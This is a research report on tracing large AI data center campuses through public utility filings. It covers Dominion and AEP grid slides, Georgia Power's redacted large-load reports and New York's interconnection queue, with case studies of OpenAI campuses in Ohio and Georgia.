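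Pegasus first appeared in the July 2024 slides as a substation for an unnamed data center complex. In the Hornbaker case, Dominion proposed connecting it to the Hornbaker and Devlin stations. The case also put the names of participating companies in the public file: the data center developer STACK Infrastructure, JK Land Holdings, Mortenson Development and South Point Phase II.

The order doesn't identify any of the four companies as a customer of the Pegasus or Devlin station. STACK may be one, but it had reason enough to take part because the proposed line between the stations crosses its property. According to the order, the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) has made three requests in the area, for a total of more than 620 megawatts by 2035. If Hornbaker accounts for 300 of those megawatts, the other two requests, probably for Pegasus and Devlin, total more than 320. The projected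 loads for Pegasus and Devlin in 2029 add up to only 198 megawatts.

The data center behind the Letterkenny substation remains unidentified. The substation's slide gives Henrico County as the location but names no town. One possible match is a campus proposed by Hourigan Development in the eastern part of the county. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibit of Brian Jenkins*, Jenkins (2023) described Hourigan's "VAH Data Center Campus" to the state regulator while supporting Dominion's preferred route for a new power line. The company's zoning application was less specific, listing data centers as one possible use alongside manufacturing and offices, according to Henrico Citizen's *Developer proposing $1B data center, office park in eastern Henrico*. Neither source mentions Letterkenny.

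Another candidate area is the White Oak Technology Park, also in eastern Henrico. Dominion Energy's *Technology Blvd. Electric Transmission Project* describes a new line to serve growth there but doesn't name Letterkenny or any customer either. The regulator approved the line in February 2026. At the July 2024 meeting alone, Dominion presented five Henrico substations for data centers, with a combined projected load of 1,455 megawatts in the summer of 2029, so the county and the date are far from enough to match a substation to a particular data center.

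Siting maps can sometimes help identify an unnamed company. Dominion Energy's *Centreport 230 kV Electric Transmission Project* (2024) includes a map of Stafford County that marks the "Customer Data Center Parcels." The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) in that case calls the company only "the Customer," but anyone could look up the marked parcels in county land records. The registered owner might still be a holding company, or a seller that hasn't yet transferred the land to the developer.

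Contracts are part of the reason customers go unnamed. *Who Should Pay for Haymarket Transmission Project*, a post on the Virginia blog Bacon's Rebellion, reported that a confidentiality agreement prevented Dominion from identifying the customer in an earlier dispute over a substation in Haymarket. The post said the customer was widely believed to be Amazon Web Services. Developers can identify themselves, as Hourigan did when it wanted a particular route approved.

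#### One campus, several substations

Dominion caps each project in its large-load queue at 300 megawatts, according to States Newsroom's *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* (2026). The cap probably follows from the planning rule that affected Atlas, which treats a possible loss of 300 megawatts as a violation. A developer who wants 900 megawatts would need at least three projects, each with its own name and reference number. A figure of 300 megawatts on a slide may therefore be the cap on one connection rather than the demand of the whole campus.

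The Amethyst, Garnet and Topaz substations seem to belong to one campus. Dominion presented all three at the November 2025 meeting, at 300 megawatts each, for data centers in Chesterfield County. The requested dates are October 2028, October 2030 and October 2031. If the substations do serve one campus, its capacity would grow roughly from 300 to 600 to 900 megawatts on those dates. The evidence for this is weak, since it consists of their gemstone names and consecutive reference numbers, and Dominion never states that the three share a customer.

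Older records from another Chesterfield case show why such guesses are risky. The Virginia State Corporation Commission described requests for about 800 megawatts made in 2022 and 2023 by two companies, which it called Customers A and B. Dominion planned several stations there as one transmission project, so an outsider who grouped them by location could easily mistake two customers for one. Names can also be misleading, since Dominion's July 2024 solution slide for Allen Creek had the heading "Butler Farm," apparently left over from another project.

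When a cooperative needs more power from the transmission grid, it applies to Dominion on its customers' behalf, as Rappahannock did for Guss, so the slide doesn't list the data center as the applicant. Dominion's direct customers don't appear as applicants either, because the company's own distribution business files their requests with its transmission planners. Finding a data center's owner doesn't necessarily identify its users, since all the tenants of a shared data center may get power from the same substation.

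### Withdrawals and the size of the queue

A request can also be withdrawn after Dominion has designed the substation. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2026) for the September 8 meeting lists eight withdrawn requests for data center substations. Four had reached the solution stage, including Flamingo, in Hanover County, for which Dominion had planned a $30 million connection on land the customer already owned. The other four had reached only the need stage.

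Six of the eight withdrawn requests were NOVEC's, for substations in Prince William County. Four of those, called Artemis, Hera, Nero and Caesar, were for 300 megawatts each. The eight totaled more than 1,500 megawatts. Dominion gives no reason for the withdrawals and doesn't connect them to a named campus. The customers may have abandoned their sites, failed to get local approval or submitted new requests under other names. Dominion announces the cancellations, so an outsider can remove these substations from a list of planned sites.

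The eight withdrawals are a small part of Dominion's queue. Customers had requested roughly 70 gigawatts by early 2026, of which about 25 had projected connection dates through 2031, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026). Dominion was still studying the other 45 and had not assigned them dates. States Newsroom gives 75 gigawatts for the undated group, which conflicts with the figures Dominion filed with its regulator and presented in June.

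If each project is limited to 300 megawatts, the dated requests alone would require at least 84 connections. These connections are also much larger than most of the data centers already in Virginia. JoJack reports that the state had 451 data centers in 2024 using 3,583 megawatts, an average of about 8 megawatts each. A single 300-megawatt connection running at 70% would draw as much power as 26 average data centers.

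Adding up the megawatts on the slides would overstate future demand. The projects with dates total 25 gigawatts. Even at 70% of capacity, they would draw 17.5 gigawatts, more than the 16.6 gigawatts Dominion forecasts for all its own data center customers in 2046. The two figures don't cover exactly the same customers, because the queue includes cooperatives' requests, but Dominion clearly doesn't expect every project to arrive on time and fill up.

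DiGangi (2026) reported in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* that Dominion had 54.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in various stages of contracting by October 2026. That was up from 47 gigawatts in July 2025. Capacity under electric service agreements grew from 9.8 gigawatts to more than 12 gigawatts, about three times the 4-gigawatt data center peak that Blackwell reported for 2025.

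## Southern Ohio: an unnamed 800-megawatt request that became an OpenAI campus

In Virginia, an outsider can follow a data center's substation for years without learning who the customer is. A case in southern Ohio tests these records better because the companies eventually named themselves. In early 2026, an unnamed customer wanted 800 megawatts near Piketon, a village in Pike County. By August, the public knew that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, was developing a campus there more than ten times that size, and that OpenAI would be the tenant.

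### February: a customer near Piketon

The local utility, AEP Ohio, belongs to American Electric Power (AEP), which, like Dominion, presents its supplemental projects at PJM meetings. AEP introduced the Piketon need, numbered AEP-2026-OH004, on February 3, 2026. PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee* (2026), AEP's slides for a second meeting on April 7, describes a customer's request for service for 800 megawatts of new demand near Piketon by December 2027.

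The request was probably the same in February. When a customer changes a request, AEP presents the need again, as it did for a site in Heath, Ohio, in PJM's *Western Sub Regional RTEP* (2026), another set of slides from April. But AEP lists only one need meeting for Piketon. Under PJM's schedule, utilities post their slides ten days before a need meeting, so the request was probably public by late January.

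A reader at that point would have known the location, size and date, but not the customer's industry. AEP writes only "a customer," while Dominion writes "a data center customer" on its slides. A data center was the best guess, since most large-load requests are for data centers. But Piketon is the site of a former uranium enrichment plant that used a great deal of power for decades, so another heavy industrial user was plausible.

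About two weeks later, in mid-February, the guess became easy. The Trump administration unveiled plans for a data center there under a trade deal with Japan, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center, Largest Gas Power* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that the plans included a $33 billion gas power plant in Piketon, which SB Energy would operate to help supply data centers. Anyone who had seen the 800-megawatt request could now connect it to a developer and an industry, and could guess that it was only a first phase, since the plant would generate 9,200 megawatts.

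Land records would have been less helpful in February. SB Energy had started surveying farmland around the old plant in late 2025, but the documents that mention the surveys reached the state only in May. Those documents also show that three companies, Woodburn Heights, Green Eyes and Roe Farms, owned most of the private land. SB Energy had only options to buy it, so a search for the company among the county's landowners would probably have found nothing.

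### March and April: everyone but the tenant

On March 20 the Energy Department, SB Energy and AEP Ohio announced a 10-gigawatt data center campus at the former enrichment plant. AEP Ohio (2026) said that SB Energy would pay $4.2 billion for new 765-kilovolt transmission lines and that the site would begin receiving power in 2029. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) adds that SB Energy was leasing federal land and would start with 189 acres. An outsider could now learn the developer, site, full size and general purpose from press releases alone.

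The 2029 date conflicts with the December 2027 date in the request, probably because the two refer to different equipment. AEP Ohio's announcement was about the 765-kilovolt lines that the full campus needs, but the first 800 megawatts can come from the existing 345-kilovolt network. Anyone who read only the press release would have expected the campus to start at least a year later than the date in the request.

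According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, trade journalists were also reporting by the end of March that the initial phase would be 800 megawatts, with service planned for 2028. This is the best evidence that the request was for the campus. AEP's slides never connect the need number to SB Energy, but the place and size match and the dates are close, so the request is very unlikely to have come from another customer.

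AEP posted its April slides on March 27, a week after its representatives attended the groundbreaking with SB Energy, but still wrote only "a customer." The omission looks like convention rather than secrecy. AEP Transmission's *Piketon Area Improvements Project*, a public web page about the larger lines, describes a data center campus at the former plant and also calls its developer only "the customer."

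The slides added engineering details. AEP planned a switching station called Monza, connected by two 1.8-mile lines to its existing Don Marquis station. Two 0.2-mile lines would connect Monza to the customer's site. The connection would cost $156.6 million, including $131.5 million for the switching station, and AEP expected to finish on December 31, 2027.

The length of the lines means the customer's end of the connection must be within two miles of Don Marquis, an area of less than 13 square miles. The buildings could extend well beyond that area, but anyone with satellite images could search it in an afternoon.

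The cost is a much less useful clue. Monza would cost about six times as much as Dominion's Slayden Creek connection for less than three times the capacity. That may be partly because Monza includes a large device to keep the voltage steady. AEP doesn't explain why the station needs the device, and it isn't evidence of AI training, since other large loads can need voltage support too.

AEP went from the need to a solution in two months, compared with two years for Slayden Creek. The project was still in "scoping" in April, so the 2027 date was an early estimate.

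### May to November: the parcels, the tenant and the full load

SB Energy applied to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency for a permit on May 28 because construction would affect wetlands and streams. According to Forster, the application includes maps of the individual parcels, which cover about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland north and east of the old plant. The application gave a far more exact location than the grid slides did, and it named the developer.

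The application also made it easy for someone compiling a list from public documents to count 20 gigawatts when only 10 were planned. It described a 10-gigawatt complex on private land, but SB Energy had announced a 10-gigawatt complex on federal land in March. When Forster asked whether there would be two, a spokesperson said the company planned 10 gigawatts across both properties and hadn't decided how to divide it.

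In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease the campus. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) confirmed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, with construction continuing through 2032. It expected the first 800 megawatts in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure." That fits the Monza design, which needs only about four miles of new line.

PJM's own process did not reflect the full size of the campus until October, nearly seven months after the developer announced a campus of that size. Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, reported that PJM had filed plans with regulators to study a project called Flagship, with roughly 10 gigawatts of data center load and 10.2 gigawatts of gas generation.

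In November, Pike County (2026) published a proposed agreement with SB Energy for up to seventeen data center buildings, with OpenAI as the tenant. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the project's filings, gives the leased capacity as 8,024 megawatts. If SB Energy builds all seventeen buildings, they would average about 472 megawatts of computing equipment each.

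By then, at least five figures were in circulation for the same campus.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 800 MW | The requested grid connection for the first phase |
| 4,250 MW | Computing equipment in the part of the project that Nvidia first agreed to back financially |
| 8,024 MW | All the computing equipment covered by OpenAI's lease |
| 9,200 MW | The gas generation announced in February |
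| About 10,000 MW | The total data center load that PJM plans to study |

The total load, including cooling and other equipment, is about a quarter higher than the computing capacity. At that ratio, an 800-megawatt connection would supply about 640 megawatts of computing equipment. OpenAI didn't specify whether its "first 800 megawatts" meant the computing equipment or the total load. If it meant the computing equipment, the connection in AEP's slides would be too small.

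### How good the early record was

The slides were most accurate about the first phase. They gave its location to within a couple of miles and the exact size that OpenAI announced six months after the need meeting. The dates also agree, since a station that opens on the last day of 2027 would allow the machines to start in 2028. But the slides and the announcement both describe plans. In mid-November 2026, Pike County still expected construction to begin that year, and nobody yet knows when the power will arrive.

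The request was a badly misleading measure of the whole campus. It covered one connection, about 8% of the eventual load, and contained no indication of further phases. Outsiders learned the full size from the developer and the government.

The slides also didn't identify the tenant, and AEP may not have known who it would be. OpenAI announced its lease more than six months after the need meeting, and SB Energy could have asked for power before it had a tenant. If AEP had published the applicant's name in February, the name would presumably have been SB Energy. A well-informed reader might then have guessed OpenAI from its partnership with SoftBank in Stargate, a program to build AI data centers, but not from the size of the request. Data Center Frontier called OpenAI an "obvious possibility" as early as March.

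OpenAI said it needed the capacity for "frontier training and growing demand for our products," which covers both training new models and running finished ones. It didn't say how much of the campus would be used for each.

The best evidence of how much of the campus is running may come from outside the grid process. OpenAI has promised an annual report that includes the project's energy use. Under Pike County's proposed terms, the company would also pay about $5.4 million a year for each operational building, so the county's receipts would show how many were running each year.

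Growth beyond the first 800 megawatts should be easier to see in advance. It depends on new power plants and on the 765-kilovolt lines, including a roughly 50-mile line to a substation near the Ohio River. The lines need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that reviews large energy projects. The first part of the gas plant, about 2 gigawatts, also needs the board's approval, and its developer wants to start operating it in phases from the third quarter of 2028. If either approval is delayed, the later data center buildings will probably be late.

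### Four other requests from the same meeting

The April 7 slides also include four large requests in and around New Albany, a suburb northeast of Columbus where several technology companies are building data centers. They make a useful comparison with Piketon because the utility, format and date are the same.

| Town | Request | Requested date |
|---|---|---|
| Johnstown | 415 MW | June 1, 2030 |
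| Sunbury | New connection, 787 MW at its eventual peak | June 1, 2030 |
| New Albany | New connection, 429 MW | June 1, 2030 |
| New Albany | 638 MW more at the planned Curleys substation | Not given |

AEP doesn't name any of these customers or describe any as a data center. None can be confidently tied to a company, although some leads are better than others.

Meta is the best candidate in Johnstown. Data Center Map's *3439-3445 Clover Valley Road*, an industry directory entry, reports that Sidecat, a company that works on Meta's data centers, bought land there for $42 million on December 24, 2025. That was less than four months before AEP presented the request. But the directory classes the site as banked land, so Meta may have no immediate plans for it. Another possible customer is Cologix, a data center company that is planning an AI campus in Johnstown, according to Blackridge Research's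 *Top 5 Data Center Projects in Ohio (USA)*.

A customer with a Johnstown address could be extending a campus in New Albany. AEP lists the Johnstown request under its Green Chapel substation. That is apparently one of the new substations that AEP Transmission's *Vassell* project page describes off Green Chapel Road in New Albany.

The only lead for Sunbury comes from Data Center Observer, an online directory that lists an announced Amazon site there but gives no capacity. Amazon is a reasonable first guess for the 787-megawatt request, but an outsider would need a land purchase, a permit or a company statement to support it.

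The 429-megawatt request could belong to any of several companies in New Albany. Meta is building a very large AI campus there called Prometheus. Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update* describes work at its site on Beech Road. Amazon has a new campus planned along Beech and Miller roads, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Hyperscale Data Center*. Baxtel also reports that the developer QTS wants eight more buildings on Babbitt and Miller roads, and that its rival Karis Critical has bought 115 acres in the city. AEP's slide gives no street or map coordinates that would make one of these companies more likely than the others.

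Curleys has the most detailed public record of the four. AEP filed plans for the substation with the Ohio Power Siting Board in the spring. Development Docket's *AEP Ohio Files 345-kV Transmission Plan for Licking County Data Center Corridor* (2026) summarizes the legal notice, which puts the station at the intersection of Johnstown Utica and Tippet roads, with two double-circuit lines to the customer's facility. AEP had already filed for a temporary line to supply the customer's early construction work, so the customer is very likely real and building. The filing doesn't name the customer, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Intel all have campuses in the same corridor.

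Curleys could be either Amazon's planned campus or Microsoft's construction site, and AEP's slide doesn't show which. The total size is also uncertain, because the 638 megawatts are an increase and the slide doesn't give the capacity the customer had previously requested.

### Why New Albany is harder

An outsider who knew of a data center project in Piketon could match it to the 800-megawatt request mainly by location, because AEP Ohio had received few requests outside central Ohio. Under its new data center tariff, the utility gave developers until September 8, 2025, to request a formal study. It received requests for 36 sites, totaling about 13,000 megawatts (AEP Ohio, 2025). Of these, 32 were in central Ohio and averaged about 300 megawatts. The other four were elsewhere in the utility's territory and averaged about 800 megawatts.

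In New Albany, a request described in the same detail could match many candidates. On April 15, AEP presented three more requests there: a new connection for 244 megawatts and increases of 50 and 216 megawatts at two planned substations. With the two from the April 7 meeting, the suburb had five requests totaling 1,577 megawatts. They could come from five customers or from one company expanding several sites.

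The 244-megawatt customer wants power on June 1, 2030, the same day as the customers in Johnstown and Sunbury and the one behind the 429-megawatt request, so the dates don't help to tell them apart. One company could have filed all four requests, but June 1 is also the start of PJM's annual capacity period. The shared date may reflect when AEP expects to have capacity more than when the customers' buildings will be ready.

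AEP's project numbers are no better a guide to which projects belong to the same campus. Curleys is S3442.8, and the planned Fiesta and Tasjan substations are S3442.11 and S3442.13, but the shared prefix evidently identifies a package of grid work and doesn't imply a single customer. A table compiled by the Union of Concerned Scientists shows that the first five projects in the S3442 group came from five separate requests, totaling 1,223 megawatts.

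Publicity made an even bigger difference than geography. The Piketon campus was part of a trade deal, and the federal government wanted people to know about it. Its backers announced the place, the developer and eventually the tenant, and the size of the first phase was public by March. Companies in New Albany have announced campuses too, but an outsider can't match 429 megawatts to any of them without knowing how much power each company wants at each connection.

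Even without the announcements, SB Energy's environmental application would have identified the developer in late May, nearly four months after the need meeting. Similar filings to the Ohio EPA by the New Albany Company, a developer in New Albany, revealed Amazon's plans for 29 data centers, Data Center Frontier reported. Someone trying to identify AEP's customers would probably do better to start with these filings and then look for a grid request nearby.

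Curleys may also become easier to identify once AEP finishes construction, which it expected to do in early 2027. Satellite images should then show which campus the lines from the substation reach. The customers who want power in 2030 may not have broken ground, so satellite images may not reveal their sites for some time.

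## Georgia: customer names blacked out, megawatts left visible

Dominion and AEP publish the county or town of a new connection, but now rarely show how its load will grow. Georgia Power, by contrast, files a quarterly list of the large projects that have approached it for power. The list gives each project's size, starting date and expected load for every year to 2037, but Georgia Power blacks out the names and locations.

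### Why Georgia Power files the list

Georgia Power needs approval from the state's Public Service Commission before it adds major power plants. The commission's *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026) describes one such approval, for 9,885 megawatts, about 80% of it to serve data centers and other new large customers. If those customers never arrive, households could have to pay for the plants. Because of that risk, a settlement in an earlier planning case requires Georgia Power to report every quarter on the demand it expects from large customers. A 2025 settlement requires the reports to also include the date each new project was first listed.

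The commission doesn't approve the construction, location or operation of data centers, so it needs the list mainly to check a forecast. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026), filed on May 15, puts the total pipeline at 76,200 megawatts, more than four times the utility's summer peak in 2024. Large projects make up 73,100 megawatts of it. Customers have committed to only 12,400 megawatts, by signing a contract or a formal request for service.

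The attachment has a row for each of 113 large projects. Of these, 22 have contracts, 9 have requests for service and 82 are still in technical review.

| Question | What the public can see | What Georgia Power blacks out |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Inside or outside Georgia Power's territory | City, county and GPS coordinates |
| How large is it? | Announced load | Nothing |
| When will it run? | Quarter of first service, and load for each year to 2037 | Nothing |
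| Who is it for? | Nothing | Project name |
| What is it doing? | A category, such as "Data Center/Crypto" | Nothing |

*Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Trokey, Drugan and Pol, 2025), written for the commission's staff, defines announced load as a project's peak demand once its ramp is complete. Despite the term, the customer may not have announced anything publicly. The testimony gives the threshold for a large project as 115 megawatts for a commercial customer, such as a data center, and 45 megawatts for an industrial one.

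Commissioners and their staff can see the GPS coordinates, so they know each site's location more precisely than readers of Dominion's slides do. They may still not know who the user is, because a project name can be a code name.

Georgia Power redacts inconsistently. In the cover letter to the May report, it blacked out the number of megawatts that customers had committed to in April, but a footnote on the first page of the report gives the number as 3,200. Georgia Power (2026) had already announced on April 23 that 32 customers had committed to about 15,600 megawatts, which is one customer and 3,200 megawatts more than at the end of March.

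### The 3,210-megawatt row

Only one project in the May attachment was close to 3,200 megawatts, a 3,210-megawatt data center in Georgia Power's territory with first service in the second quarter of 2028. A careful reader could have worked out in May that a single customer had just committed to a data center of that size, but not who the customer was or where in that territory it would be.

OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt campus on July 22, as Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reported. Georgia Power (2026) confirmed the same day that it would supply about 3,200 megawatts to the site, in Effingham County near Savannah.

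Georgia Power's letter to the commission five weeks later, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), makes the match almost certain. It covers a signed contract for exactly 3,210 megawatts. The letter doesn't name the customer, and Georgia Power filed the whole contract as a trade secret. But the letter gives the approval date as August 26, the same day commission staff cleared the OpenAI contract, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026).

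OpenAI supplied the name, but the row gives a yearly schedule that the announcements lacked. The planned load is 1,200 megawatts in 2028, 1,500 in 2029, 2,800 in 2030 and the full 3,210 in 2031. The Current's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026) reported only that the power would arrive in phases from 2028 to 2032. The previous quarter's report listed the same project as reaching full load in 2032, so the customer seems to have brought its plans forward. These figures are planned peaks. OpenAI has also agreed to offer up to 1,000 megawatts of flexible demand, so it could draw much less when the grid is short of power.

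The exact location came from other records. The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) places the campus in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub. A regional planning review published a site plan for the 1,400-acre development under the name Project Camellia, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*.

Kadoa, a company that tracks US data centers, warns in its *Georgia Data Center Power Pipeline* that a megawatt figure in these reports can "never be attributed" to a specific site. That is too strong, but matching OpenAI's campus to a project on the list did involve some luck. The previous quarter's list had two projects of 3,255 megawatts each, which Georgia Power then cut to 3,210 and 1,400. If OpenAI had made its announcement a few months earlier, both projects would have matched its campus equally well. Two developers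 may have been competing for the same tenant, or the projects may have been unrelated.

### Why size rarely identifies the others

Of the 31 committed customers in the May report, 20 have a megawatt figure that appears only once among all 113 projects. That would be enough to identify them if companies announced their power needs to the nearest megawatt, but companies usually round. The table shows how many projects would match an announced figure rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt.

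| Committed data center | First service | Planned ramp | Rounded size | Projects that round to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,210 MW (committed in April) | Q2 2028 | 1,200 MW in 2028, full in 2031 | 3.2 GW | 1 |
| 1,429 MW | Q2 2024 | 768 MW in 2026, full in 2029 | 1.4 GW | 5 |
| 1,400 MW | Q2 2028 | Full in 2028 | 1.4 GW | 5 |
| 1,400 MW | Q4 2027 | 350 MW in 2027, full in 2029 | 1.4 GW | 5 |
| 901 MW | Q4 2027 | 120 MW in 2027, full in 2031 | 0.9 GW | 5 |
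| 800 MW | Q1 2027 | 600 MW in 2027, full in 2028 | 0.8 GW | 3 |

Only the first of these has a convincing match. Georgia Power's filings don't link the other five to any company, and a match based on size alone would be little better than a guess. Size is even less useful for matching further down the list, where 15 projects would round to half a gigawatt.

The 1,429-megawatt customer is the most promising of the five to identify, mainly because probably few campuses in Georgia began service in the spring of 2024 and plan to draw 768 megawatts in 2026. Its site is also outside Georgia Power's territory. An outsider who knew when a campus opened, where it was and who supplied its power could test a match without relying on its size.

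Some sizes recur, apparently because developers build in standard units. Thirteen projects have loads that are multiples of 72 megawatts, including five of exactly 216, and several grow in steps of 72. The pattern could reflect one developer's standard building or a common size of electrical equipment, so it isn't good evidence that the projects share an owner.

The yearly figures make it much easier to follow a project from one report to the next. Georgia Power notes in the May attachment that it has split one earlier project in two. It blacks out the names, but readers can still identify the project from its yearly ramps.

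| Load in megawatts | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project in the previous report | 72 | 216 | 288 | 360 | 432 |
| A 216 MW project with a contract | 72 | 216 | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| A 216 MW project with a request for service | 0 | 0 | 72 | 144 | 216 |

The last two rows add up to the first in every year, so they are almost certainly the old project split in two. Georgia Power counts both among its 31 committed customers, so separate rows in the list can belong to the same company, or even the same campus.

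### Campuses that the list leaves out

A large new customer in Georgia can choose its electricity supplier, so a data center inside Georgia Power's territory may buy from an electric cooperative. Likewise, seven of Georgia Power's 31 committed customers are outside its territory. Their combined load is 2,850 megawatts, including 1,429 megawatts from one customer.

Georgia Power doesn't report on campuses that another supplier has won, so a reader looking for Meta's or Microsoft's Georgia sites in the list first has to find out who supplies them. A campus might also be missing because it is below the 115-megawatt threshold or its developer approached Georgia Power after the quarter ended.

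### "Broken ground" and "online"

The main table in the May report divides the 31 committed customers by construction status. Twenty-one, totaling 8,493 megawatts, have broken ground, and ten, totaling 3,864 megawatts, have not. These figures match the attachment row by row and add up to 12,357 megawatts, which Georgia Power rounds to 12,400.

"Broken ground" is good evidence that a project is real, since somebody is paying for work on the site, but the customer may not have signed a contract. Two data centers in this group, of 432 and 225 megawatts, still had only requests for service. The label also doesn't show how much of the campus is under construction, because Georgia Power counts a project's whole announced load once work begins. A six-building campus adds the same amount to the 8,493 megawatts whether work has just started on the first building or all six are nearly finished.

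A contract doesn't prove that construction has started. One data center had a contract for 120 megawatts and a first-service date in the third quarter of 2026, but it had not broken ground by the end of March. Its schedule may have slipped, or it may be moving into an existing building.

Georgia Power describes ten of the 21 customers as "online" without identifying them. The attachment narrows the candidates to the eleven customers with first-service dates by the end of March. "Online" means only that a site has begun to take power. The 1,429-megawatt campus, for example, has had service since 2024 but is expected to reach little more than half its full load in 2026.

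Customers expected their committed data centers to reach a total of about 1,600 megawatts in 2026. In August, Utility Dive reported that Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, had just over 1,200 megawatts of data center load on its whole system, which also covers parts of Alabama and Mississippi. The comparison is rough, partly because some customers were due to start or expand later in the year, but it suggests that data centers were not growing faster than planned.

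Trokey and colleagues on the commission staff had already testified in November 2025 that large loads were arriving below Georgia Power's forecast, mainly because data centers drew less power than expected or canceled. Georgia Power wrote in May that its committed customers were progressing "without material delays," but its own attachment lists delays for at least two of them. A 233-megawatt data center had pushed back its first service date by two years since the previous report, and a 145-megawatt one had pushed its date back by a year.

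Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the customer. Georgia Power signed many of them in 2023 and 2024, before the commission approved stricter rules, and Trokey and colleagues explain that those customers can leave without a penalty. In November 2025, contracts under the new rules backed only about 1,900 megawatts of the new supply that Georgia Power wanted. The public list has no column for how binding a contract is, so readers can't tell a 2023 contract from one with heavy termination payments.

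### Turnover in the pipeline

Projects without commitments come and go quickly. Utility Dive reported that 14.3 gigawatts left the large-load pipeline in the third quarter of 2025. That was about 25% of the 56.8 gigawatts in it when the quarter began. New projects added 6.8 gigawatts and existing ones grew by 1.6 gigawatts, so the pipeline ended the quarter at 50.9 gigawatts. Two quarters later it had reached 73.1 gigawatts.

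Commitments have been far steadier. In Kadoa's compilation of the reports, they never fell from one quarter to the next between early 2024 and early 2026, and they rose by about 2.2 gigawatts in the quarter when 14.3 gigawatts left the pipeline. The 31 committed rows are a much better starting point for listing real sites than the 82 rows in technical review.

The first quarter of 2026 was calmer, with six projects totaling 2,850 megawatts leaving the list and thirteen totaling 12,626 megawatts joining it. Georgia Power gives only a vague reason for each exit, listing three as "Withdrawn or No Bid," two as "Other" and one as "Site Specific." Since customers can choose their supplier, a project that leaves the list may still go ahead with power from a cooperative.

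Projects that stay also change. Ten had a different announced load from the previous quarter, including one that roughly doubled, from 780 to 1,600 megawatts. Eighteen had a new first-service date. Seven moved back by one to two years, and eleven moved forward by three to eighteen months. An outsider who matched a project by its size or date in February might not have recognized it in May.

### The August agreement on public reports

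OpenAI's contract was the seventh that commission staff had reviewed under the new rules, and Georgia Power completely blacked out the public versions of all seven, according to AJC. The secrecy drew more complaints this time because of the customer's size. The environmental group NRDC objected in *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* that ratepayers could see nothing of a deal that might require billions of dollars in new infrastructure.

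Commission staff and Georgia Power responded with a joint statement on August 26 (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). Georgia Power agreed to file a public report twice a year on the performance of its large data center customers as a group, with an update on their operations. It will also publish a summary of each new contract when it submits the contract for review. The summary of the OpenAI contract was due within ten days.

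The agreement is in force. The commissioners didn't have to vote on it because the rules leave the review of individual contracts to staff, who accepted the OpenAI contract on the basis of these promises. Commissioners from both parties said they supported the result. November's elections have since given Democrats a majority on the commission. In *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*, Swartz (2026) expects this to lead to fights with the utility over power bills and clean energy. The new majority could also press for more disclosure.

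The new documents may not reveal much about individual sites. The joint statement does not require Georgia Power to name a customer or a county, and the operational update could consist of totals. The contract summaries look more useful. If a summary includes the exact number of megawatts, as the August 27 letter did, readers could match it to a row in the quarterly list. They would then see the planned load for every year to 2037, about a month before the contract takes effect, but would still need a company announcement or a local planning file to learn whose data center it was.

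Georgia Power must also write to the commission within 15 days if a large customer gives notice that it is ending its contract early. If those letters are public and give the contract's size, they would show which row had dropped out, much sooner than the next quarterly report.

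## New York's public queue and the proposal for one in PJM

Georgia Power publishes each project's size and yearly ramp but blacks out its name and location. New York's grid operator, NYISO, names large loads and their developers in its public interconnection queue, a list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. PJM has a public queue for power plants but none for loads. In 2026 federal regulators pressed NYISO and PJM to change how they study large loads, and the changes could affect how much the public learns about each site.

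### Which loads New York lists

NYISO's *Load Interconnection Projects System Impact Study (SIS) Procedure* (2025) requires a new load to go through NYISO if it is larger than 10 megawatts and connects at 115 kilovolts or more, or if it is at least 80 megawatts and connects at a lower voltage. The same thresholds apply to expansions. Smaller projects go through only the local utility.

Ten megawatts is a low threshold for an AI site, so a campus large enough for a major training run should be in the queue unless it generates all its own power or its developer has split it into very small pieces. NYISO partly guards against splitting by asking customers about earlier phases, including those too small for its own process.

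NYISO counted six large loads in its queue in 2022, totaling 1,045 megawatts, and 29 in July 2025, totaling nearly 6,055 megawatts. By the end of 2025, the queue had 48 loads totaling about 12,000 megawatts, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. The queue includes chip factories and other manufacturers as well as data centers, so these totals don't measure AI computing.

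NYISO's forecasters expected 2,500 to 4,000 of the 6,055 megawatts (41% to 66%) to be on the grid by 2035. The NYISO Market Monitoring Unit's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) says that NYISO tracks each project's permits and construction but has no way of predicting how many developers will finish building.

Project 1731 is a good example of what a single entry reveals. It is a 300-megawatt project called "New York State Artificial Intelligence Data Center" in St. Lawrence, in the far north of the state. The developer, ZeroC Data Centers, LLC, made its request on March 14, 2025. These details come from Infrasure's *New York State Artificial Intelligence Data Center*, an entry in a commercial directory. NYISO's own spreadsheet also has columns for the connection point and the proposed in-service date.

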